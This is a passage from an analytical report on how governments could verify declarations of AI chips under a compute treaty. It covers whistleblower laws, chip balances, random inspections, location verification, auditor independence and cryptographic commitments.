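No treaty provides a channel for reporting undeclared chips, and current laws mostly protect employees who report safety problems at AI companies. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A technician who noticed 2,000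 undeclared chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. No American law generally requires owners to declare their chips, so leaving some out might not be illegal.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act by providers of general-purpose models. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can reply with questions. The EU's general protection against retaliation was due to extend to reports about the AI Act in August 2026. Because the act does not require an inventory of chips, the tool is more likely to expose a false figure for training compute than a hidden data centre.

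One of two relevant U.S. bills, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would forbid AI companies to retaliate against people who report security weaknesses or violations. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to deal with a specific danger, even if no law forbade the conduct. The bill's sponsor, Senator Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

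Employees can have a strong financial reason to stay silent. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is closer to the problem of hidden compute, because it would pay people to report illegal chip exports. The Senate has passed it, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Informants whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. A fine like Bosch's, about $36 million, would mean an award of $3.6 million to $10.8 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report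 and update the informant every 30 days.

A House version has had support from both parties since it appeared in December 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*). But the reward bill is not among the four chip bills that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists as candidates for the year-end defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

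Some informants can already seek rewards by other routes. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists a Justice Department pilot programme and lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which fit cases of tariff evasion and fraud in government contracts. The article quotes a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in encouraging them. A reward based on fines works best against a company with assets in America. If the smuggler is a shell company in Malaysia that closes before it pays, an informant entitled to 30% of the fine receives nothing.

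### How often do insiders expose fraud?

The best statistics on whistleblowing come from company fraud. For *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases that its members had investigated in 138 countries and territories. Most involved people stealing from or deceiving their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. About half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly 22% of the cases.

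A company that hides chips from a government is more like a company that deceives its investors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged cases of that kind of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the American stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. That is fairly good evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing, although health care may differ in other ways. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being dismissed, forced out or given a much-altered job.

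Tips can account for 43% of detected frauds even if a company hiding chips has a much lower chance of being exposed by one, because that figure leaves out undetected frauds. Suppose 100 companies commit fraud and 30 are caught, 13 of them through tips. Tips then account for 43% of detected frauds but only 13% of all frauds. If auditors caught fewer companies, the share of detected frauds due to tips would rise even if the number of tips stayed the same.

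*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimated that about a third of frauds at large American companies are discovered. If that rate applied to their earlier cases, employees would have exposed about 6% of all frauds. Chips could be easier or harder to hide than false accounts, and nobody has comparable data for secret government projects.

### A model with 500 insiders

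Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the builders and most of the suppliers. If a secret project had 500 insiders, and each independently had a 0.2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

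That figure is almost certainly too high for a well-run secret project, partly because insiders tend to share the same loyalties. If nobody would ever talk in half of all such projects, and each person had a 0.4% chance of talking in the other half, the average would still be 0.2%, but the chance of a report would fall to about 43%. This is because the extra willingness to talk is concentrated in projects where someone would probably have talked anyway.

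Managers can also divide the work so that few people understand it. If only 30 of the 500 know enough to recognise a violation, the chance of a report is about 6% at the original 0.2% each. If fear of surveillance and prison cuts each person's chance to 0.02%, the chance of a report falls to about 10% with all 500 and about 0.6% with only the 30.

Real programmes suggest that low figures are plausible. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people by the late 1980s. If an average of 10,000 people worked on it for 15 years, the 0.2% rate would imply about 300 disclosures. The West had heard rumours and emigrants' accounts, but no senior insider came forward until 1989. Many of the staff probably didn't know what their work was for, and those who did could rarely travel.

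A whistleblower may also speak too late. With 2,000 hidden H100s, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes 145 days, and the chance that someone speaks within that time is only about 33%, even in the optimistic version of the model. Baker and colleagues also expect the number of potential informants to fall as AI systems take over engineering work. Developers could train those systems to report violations, but an owner planning to cheat could remove that behaviour.

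### Three disclosures that held up

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave *The Sunday Times* about 60 photographs and a detailed account of an underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. American officials had visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the plant. The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him and study the pictures before publishing the story in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had abducted him, and he served 18 years in prison.

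His evidence about the plant has stood up well. The newspaper's figure of 100 to 200 warheads was inferred from the production rates he gave, and many later estimates are nearer 90. A Cedar engineer might similarly be right about a secret training run but wrong about the company's total number of chips.

The senior Soviet insider was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Leningrad institute in the biological weapons programme and defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989. He revealed that a supposedly civilian organisation was developing weapons from plague and other diseases. British and American experts visited some of its sites in 1991. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist, confirmed much of Pasechnik's account after reaching the United States in 1992.

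In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group credited its own sources inside Iran, but many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information, so it may not have been whistleblowing. The group was right that the site existed but described it as a fuel-production plant. That December, independent analysts used satellite images to identify it as a uranium-enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors saw the centrifuges in February 2003. In 2015, the group claimed that Iran had another secret enrichment site, near Tehran, but outside experts found little evidence for it.

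### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. His account was a main basis for the mistaken American judgement in 2002 that Iraq had such weapons. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

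The Germans did not let American intelligence question him before the war, so analysts in Washington worked from reports of what he had said. He described trucks driving in and out of a building, but satellite images showed a wall across their route. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. An official American inquiry later found that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the laboratories.

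Pasechnik also wanted to live in the West, so a wish for asylum is not enough reason to disbelieve someone. The two cases differed in how well each man's story matched other evidence and in whether analysts took a failed check seriously.

### Testing a tip

A report that says only "Alder is hiding chips" is nearly useless because investigators can't check it. They can check a report that names a building, a delivery in the second week of March and a server's serial number. The supplier's records should show who bought the server, and an image or electricity meter readings might show whether the building could run 2,000 chips. Investigators can also ask about things they already know, such as the layout of Alder's declared site, to find out whether the informant worked there. A second informant helps only if the two did not get the story from the same colleague or news report.

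These checks matter because most tips produce no useful result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 financial year and paid awards to 68 people. Most of those awards were for tips from earlier years, and a true tip may not lead to a fine, but an office that takes tips about hidden chips should still expect to discard most of them.

Suppose such an office receives 200 tips about hidden sites in one country, of which 20 are true. If 80% of the true tips and 5% of the false ones pass a check against purchase and power records, 16 true tips and nine false ones remain, so 64% of the remaining tips are true. If a new reward doubled the number of false tips but added no true ones, that share would fall to 47%. A reward is worthwhile only if it attracts enough people who know something, which is a good reason to withhold payment until inspectors confirm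 the report.

Even the 25 tips that remain in the first case might be too many to inspect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) in any one country each year, and the treaty's Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China are the council's first members, so either could block an inspection prompted by a report from one of its own citizens.

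## How far can checks make a self-report trustworthy?

An inspectorate with only 20 short-notice visits a year needs some idea of how many chips are missing before it uses those visits. It can get a first estimate from a chip balance, which takes the number of chips that makers supplied and subtracts those that owners have declared, exported or scrapped and those still in transit, leaving the number unaccounted for.

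### The chip balance

Suppose that makers have supplied 1,000,000 AI chips to a country that exports none. Owners declare 900,000 and say they have scrapped 30,000, and another 40,000 are in transit:

1,000,000 − 900,000 − 30,000 − 40,000 = 30,000 unaccounted for

If the supply figure could be wrong by 5% either way, the true gap could be anything from −20,000 to 80,000. (A negative gap would mean that owners had declared chips nobody supplied.) The result is therefore compatible with complete honesty, and inspectors could not use it to accuse anyone. But they could hardly ignore it, because if the missing chips are H100s each doing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, which is half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. At the slower 16-bit rate used earlier, they would need about ten days.

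Analysts who estimate chip numbers from revenue could plausibly be off by 5%, but chipmakers know how many chips they have shipped. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could also count the chips there. If chipmakers hand over serial numbers, the authority can match lists instead of subtracting totals. A gap of 30,000 chips then becomes a list of specific chips, each with a last known buyer whom inspectors can question. Inspectors should also keep a separate balance for each model, because 30,000 missing Blackwells would provide about as much computing power as 75,000 H100s.

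The entries for scrap and transit need their own checks, since an owner could report working chips as broken. A recycler or the maker could confirm each scrapped chip by its serial number. The number of chips reported in transit could be compared with a rough estimate. If makers ship 100,000 chips a month and delivery takes 12 days, about 40,000 should be in transit at any time, so a report of 80,000 would need an explanation.

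### Where the records break

Supply records are most reliable at the factory and become less reliable with each resale. The chip designer knows which server maker bought a chip, and the server maker knows its distributor, but the distributor's customer may be a shell company. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that smuggling usually starts with a legal import into a country such as Malaysia. A shell company or distributor then relabels the chips and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others contain 10,000, which is a third of the gap in the example.

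The American government has had the same difficulty. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Indian import record for those chips could have been accurate even though they ended up in Russia. American prosecutors have also alleged that $510 million of servers were diverted, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). At the price on the Shanghai customs form described earlier, that would be about 1,900 servers, or 15,000 chips.

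Customs offices can record a chip when it crosses a border, but not when one company sells it to another in the same country, so a resale register would have to cover domestic sales too. The data centre that houses a chip could provide another independent record. A law firm's advice on Mondaq warns that American export controls may apply even to data-centre operators that only host their tenants' servers, so they should find out who owns and uses the chips and check everyone in the chain of custody. A host's list of servers would be especially useful for a chip balance, because the host knows where the chips are now, whereas the maker knows only where they first went.

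The opening inventory would be the hardest to compile. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of existing AI chips. If a treaty took effect, inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but for older ones they would depend on whatever sales records companies had kept. An owner who planned to cheat would therefore do better to hide older chips than new ones.

### Random inspection

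An owner who has hidden 30,000 chips could make the totals balance by declaring 30,000 that don't exist. Inspectors can catch this by picking entries from the declaration at random and asking to see the chips. They should read each serial number electronically from the chip itself, because printed labels are easy to fake.

Suppose that a share f of the entries is false. One random check then lands on a true entry with probability 1 − f, and n checks all land on true entries with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

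1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 5% of entries false, 59 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. That number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 59 checks are about as good for 900,000 chips as for 5,000. But 5% of a large fleet is a great many chips, and finding a smaller falsehood takes more work:

| False share | False entries among 900,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
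| 5% | 45,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 1,497 |

The owner with 30,000 invented entries would declare 930,000 chips in total, so 3.2% of the entries would be false. Inspectors would need to check 92 entries to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry.

The formula assumes that inspectors draw from the whole list. If they visit one building and check 59 chips there, their result applies mostly to that building. If an owner listed 20 sites of equal size and one was fictitious, a visit to a single random site would miss it 95% of the time. The formula also assumes that checking a false entry always exposes it. If copied serial numbers or stand-in equipment fooled inspectors half the time, the chance of finding at least one false entry with 59 checks, when 5% of entries are false, would fall from 95% to 78%.

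Owners could also move real chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and controls on what leaves the building, or gathering a country's AI chips in a few monitored facilities while their owners keep legal ownership. Another option is for inspectors to visit several sites on the same day.

Sampling also works for declarations of how chips are used. In the earlier example, Cedar Labs claimed that its chatbot needed 4,000 H100s when it needed 3,000, so a quarter of the declared chip-hours were false. If inspectors could re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and spot every false one, checking 11 pieces would give them a 96% chance of catching Cedar. If a smaller share were false, they would have to check more pieces for the same chance. Re-running the work is the difficult part, because Cedar would have to let somebody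 use its model and code.

None of these checks can find the 30,000 hidden chips, because those are missing from the list.

### Challenge inspections

To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to go to places the owner did not list, at short notice and possibly against the owner's wishes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known rules for such challenge inspections. Any member can demand one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, an inspection does not go ahead unless it is approved. The draft also gives the United States and China a veto, which seems a serious flaw in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other.

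Even the inspection rules for chemical weapons may be too slow for chips. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then keep it out of the suspected site for up to 108 hours. That adds up to five days, enough to drive 250 servers away in vans. However, the host must record vehicles leaving the site from 12 hours after the team arrives, and an emptied hall would still have its cooling units and power cables. A compute treaty could require access within a day, though states would want some time to conceal unrelated secrets.

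No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that makes an accusation suffers some embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it may also reveal what its sources told it. A fixed annual quota of inspections might help, because a visit would then look more routine and less like an accusation.

Inspectors also need good leads. Suppose 10 of 10,000 suitable buildings contain hidden chips. Visiting 20 buildings at random would give inspectors about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If they instead follow tips that are right 64% of the time, as in the example of the tip office, three visits give them a 95% chance, assuming the tips are independent. Challenge inspections can therefore produce firm evidence when someone already suspects a site, but they are very unlikely to find hidden chips otherwise.

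### Chips that report where they are

Inspectors would travel less if chips could prove their location remotely. GPS is a poor way to do this because it is easy to fake. The study *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds methods based on signal delay the most promising. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 400 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen could not reach a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away, in much less than 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

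The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports compulsory location checks, puts the method's median error at about 60 miles (100 km) with a dozen or more servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles. Either level of precision is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but would not reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, or a declared site from a nearby warehouse.

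Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind. The software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and left it to customers to install. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available for free since May 2026.

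According to Nvidia, a chip produces a signed report when a program on the server asks it for measurements of its firmware and settings. The chip signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia can recognise. Nvidia's verification service then compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass is good evidence that a genuine, unaltered Nvidia chip answered. The service also records how busy the chips are and how much power they draw, but the signature does not show whether a busy chip was training a model or running one. Signed reports are available only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not for H100s or H200s.

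On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. One supplier with customers in Malaysia said his company would gladly adopt it if that helped get shipments approved (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date and has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure, and it is smaller than the roughly 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone had imported.

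A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would go further by making the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. As introduced in 2025, the act gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, says that periodic on-site audits could replace remote checks at data centres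 with no internet connection. That exception is reasonable, but smugglers would also have a reason to keep chips offline, so the audits would have to be strict.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location does not reveal its user, and that owners can switch off location checks or route them through other networks. The first objection is right, so location checks would have to be combined with checks on tenants. Owners can also switch off the checks, but a chip that stops responding gives inspectors a weak lead. If 2% of an honest fleet of 100,000 chips is offline for repairs at any time, inspectors would have 2,000 silent chips to explain. Rerouting is less of a worry, because a detour adds delay and so can't by itself make a distant chip look close.

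### When a state holds the hardware

A government with physical possession of a chip can try to extract its secret key. If it succeeds, it can put a copy in a small device in Malaysia, which answers the timing questions while the chip works in China. The delay proves where the key is, so it shows where the chip is only if nobody has copied the key.

Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to withstand the most capable states. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two more years to develop, and then over a year to replace a large part of the world's stock. A quicker option would be to put each existing chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor, so that opening the enclosure destroys the chip. They allow one to two years to develop this and another to manufacture and fit it, and inspectors would first have to find the chips.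 Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round both built-in features and attached monitoring devices until there has been much more research.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to identify a chip without the key, using small physical peculiarities of its hardware. In small-scale tests they recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy. It is too early to know whether the method would work for millions of chips, or whether a state could build a device that imitates a particular chip.

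A rival state would also have to trust the chip's designer. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, and Nvidia denies there are any. The American government would have the same worry about a location feature designed by Huawei. For now, location checks are useful mainly against smugglers and private companies, and a treaty between great powers would have to rely on people counting chips.

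### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Human inspectors can also be unreliable, especially if they depend on the company they inspect. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

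The experiment covered 473 plants. A randomly chosen 240 stayed under the old system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their figures were accurate. The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system to compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

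Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that they made up figures so that plants would pass. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters.

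The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. But together these changes affected the behaviour of plants as well as auditors, which is good evidence that owners respond when they expect the auditor to report honestly.

If chip auditors hid violations at the old Gujarat rate, they would report only about 12% of the false entries they found. Fifty-nine checks on a list with 5% false entries would then have about a 30% chance of producing at least one report of a false entry, instead of 95%.

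Checks on chips still resemble the old system in some ways. Nvidia depends on its customers' orders, but says it will keep inspecting their sites itself, although its count of Megaspeed's chips is disputed. It also runs the service used to check whether a chip's signed report passes. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on chip sales. A levy of $10 on each of the million chips in the example would raise $10 million, and the regulator could spend part of it on repeating some of the checks. Rotating auditors would also give each one less reason to please a particular owner.

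No regulator has that power over two rival governments. A treaty could let each side choose its own inspectors, as the missile treaties did. Those inspectors would have little reason to hide a violation by the other side, but they might be tempted to exaggerate one. Joint teams would limit exaggeration because both sides would have to agree on a written count of the chips.

### Keeping declarations confidential

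An owner may accept all these checks in principle and still refuse to list its sites, for the commercial and security reasons above. Baker and colleagues add that verification without proper limits could also slow innovation and concentrate information and power with whoever runs it. These are good reasons to limit what inspectors see, but a state can also use them as an excuse to withhold information.

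The simplest reply is to disclose less. A treaty body checking only whether a country is under its cap needs a total for each chip model, not the names of tenants. Remote location checks can confirm that a chip is in a region without giving an address. During a visit, the host could cover screens and unrelated equipment, as long as inspectors can still read the serial numbers they picked.

An owner can also commit to a full declaration without showing it to anyone, usually by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document of any length. Changing one digit in the document gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the document. Alder Cloud could give inspectors the hash of its chip list on 31 March and keep the list private. If Alder later showed them the list, inspectors could recalculate the hash and see whether anyone had altered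 an entry since March.

Serial numbers need extra protection because they are easy to guess. A 13-digit serial number would have 10¹³ possible values, and a computer that tries 10¹⁰ hashes per second would test them all in about 17 minutes. Alder should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

Hashing combines well with random inspection. Alder can hash each of its 5,000 entries, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single fingerprint remains. It gives inspectors this fingerprint before they pick 59 entries at random. Alder then reveals those entries, with about 13 intermediate hashes for each to prove that they were on the original list. The inspectors still have a 95% chance of catching a list with 5% false entries, while seeing just over 1% of the list.

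*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a similar method for nuclear disarmament, with North Korea as its example. The state commits to a complete list of sites and weapons at the start, then reveals it in stages as negotiations advance. If inspectors found an undeclared weapon halfway through, the state could not quietly add it to the list. But a false declaration can be hashed as easily as a true one, so the method keeps an owner from changing a declaration unnoticed without making it more likely to be true.

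Adding random numbers to the hashes also prevents inspectors from noticing when the same chip is on two owners' lists. To catch duplicates, they would need a neutral custodian that holds the full lists and answers only agreed questions, such as the total or whether any serial number appears twice. Both sides would have to trust the custodian's staff and computers, and a single break-in could expose every site.

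Checking what the chips computed would require a more elaborate custodian. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers would check secret workloads and release only the result. They think this data centre, together with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, could make rules on AI development verifiable after a few years of serious effort, though not today. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". A custodian that only compared serial numbers would be much simpler, and could probably run on one offline computer that both sides had taken apart and inspected.

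## Which source is more reliable for which question?

A custodian that compares serial numbers can check only chips that somebody has declared, so a government would need other sources to find the rest. The most reliable source depends on what the government wants to know. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and studies described earlier, and they assume that the chip owner may have a reason to lie.

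| Question | Owner's or user's own report | Intelligence | Whistleblower | Source to trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a large site exist? | Good, unless the owner leaves it out | Good above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Good, because many people know | Intelligence |
| Exactly how many chips does a known site hold? | Good, if it lists serial numbers | Poor: estimates can differ by a factor of three | Fair, from stockroom staff | Self-report matched with the supplier's records |
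| Are there small clusters? | Poor, because they are easy to leave out | Poor without a lead | Fair, but few people may know | Suppliers' sales records, then whistleblowers |
| Who owns the chips? | Good, unless the owner uses shell companies | Fair, from payments and intercepted messages | Good, from legal and finance staff | Self-report matched with payment records |
| What do the chips compute? | Good from an honest user, but hard to check | Poor from outside; good with an agent or a break-in | Good, from engineers | Whistleblower |
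| How much compute went into a training run? | The only exact source | From outside, only an upper limit | Fair, from engineers on the run | Self-report, with parts of the run repeated |

Intelligence is the most reliable source for finding large sites, because an owner can leave a building out of a declaration but can't easily hide its cooling equipment. This advantage is shrinking as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site drawing 10 MW, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably find, could have about four times as much computing power three years from now as it would today.

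Owners can also hide chips in known buildings. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers secret rooms at declared data centres, and areas that supposedly contain no chips. A satellite might detect the construction of an extra room, but a staff technician would usually be a better source. At storage sites, the host has a simpler excuse, because it can always claim that it just shipped the missing chips. The study suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them.

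Satellite images can at best help analysts set an upper limit on training compute. If analysts believe that a site has 10,000 H100s, they can calculate that it would do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month at 40% of peak speed. A developer who claimed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that month would have to be exaggerating or using more chips. But an image of the roof couldn't show whether a developer who declared 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP was being honest or hiding 60% of the work.

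Wasil and colleagues point out that a government can inspect a data centre, a chip factory or a developer only if the suspected state consents. The most precise answers about chip numbers and training runs mostly come from methods that the suspected state can refuse.

### How the answer changes with the reporter

If a weather-forecasting company owns 2,000 H100s, faces no limit on them and has few secrets worth stealing, its own report would be the best source for every question in the table. The likely errors are wrong units and late updates. An intelligence service could spend months estimating the number of chips from the cooling equipment and still get a less accurate figure than the company would provide.

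Suppose a company in Malaysia secretly rents its chips to a Chinese customer. Its chip count may still be accurate, because the supplier already knows the number and the company gains nothing by changing it. It would falsify the customer's name instead. An authority could therefore accept the count after matching serial numbers, and concentrate on payment records and the staff who handle contracts. Whistleblowers are probably most useful against a firm like this, because its employees can report to an authority that their employer doesn't control, and might earn a share of the fine. If the company has also smuggled chips onwards, its count becomes unreliable too. The supplier's records would still show the chips at their first destination, so inspectors would have to look in the building.

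If the reporter is a rival state that controls its customs office and power companies, most third-party records are not independent of it. Foreign suppliers' records remain useful, but Wasil and colleagues note that a state could avoid leaving customs records by making its own chips or using older ones. An outside government would then depend mainly on intelligence to learn that a site exists, and on agents or defectors to learn what it is for. The state's declaration would still be useful for the sites it chose to list, since inspectors could check those entries.

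### The ratings in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues include their own comparison in an appendix to the draft treaty. One table rates the methods a government could use to find AI chips in its own country, and the other rates methods for checking on other countries. Each method is very useful, "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on", or unrated for clusters of a given size. The sizes run from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to a single chip, for which no method has a rating. Their main ratings are:

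| Method | At home | In other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful from 16 up | Very useful from 16 up |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful from 1,000 up; somewhat at 16 and 100 | Very useful from 16 up |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100 up; somewhat at 16 | Very useful from 100 up; somewhat at 16 |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful from 10,000 up; somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful from 10,000 up; somewhat at 1,000 |
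| Power monitoring | Somewhat useful from 10,000 up | Very useful from 10,000 up |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Very useful from 100 up; somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful from 16 up |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful at 16 and 100; somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat useful from 16 up | Very useful from 16 up |

These ratings are the authors' judgements. Nobody has measured how often the methods succeed at each size, and some ratings are hard to accept.

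Mandatory reporting has the top rating at every size, both at home and in a rival state. The rating is reasonable at home, because the government can fine or search an owner who doesn't report. In a rival state, foreign inspectors would depend on the government to pass on its companies' reports, and a government with a secret cluster would first remove that cluster from them. A rival state's reporting should therefore be very useful for the clusters it is willing to show but close to useless for any it hides.

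Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes higher abroad than at home because whistleblowers can supply information that foreign inspectors couldn't get any other way. That makes a tip more useful, but not more likely to arrive or to be true, and reporting a secret is riskier for an engineer in a rival state than for one at home. The rating is least convincing for 16 H100-equivalents, which is two servers, because one person could own and run both without anyone else needing to know.

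Supply-chain tracking is also rated higher abroad than at home for the smallest clusters, although Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to get complete sales records, while foreign inspectors may only be able to spot-check samples. Power monitoring shows the same pattern, even though a government can order its own power companies to hand over their data. The ratings most likely reflect how much a method adds when better ones are unavailable. If so, they are a sensible guide to where inspectors should spend money, but a poor way to decide which source to believe when two disagree.

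The satellite ratings are easier to defend. They fade at about the size where Koopmanschap and Barten also expect detection to become unreliable.

Scher and colleagues also set registration deadlines by cluster size. Authorities should register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the draft bans training. If each H100 delivers 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, 10,000 chips would take 1.2 days, 1,000 would take 12 days and 100 would take 117 days.

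However, each deadline is short enough only for the smallest clusters it covers. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could stay unregistered until day 10 but would need only 1.3 days for a banned training run, so its owner could finish seven runs before the deadline. Owners must report all their clusters on the first day, so self-reports are the main source for clusters of this size during the most dangerous week. Scher and colleagues reduce that risk by asking governments to locate the clusters of more than 1,000 H100s in their own countries before the treaty begins, but this works only if the governments want to find them.

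### What a clean declaration proves

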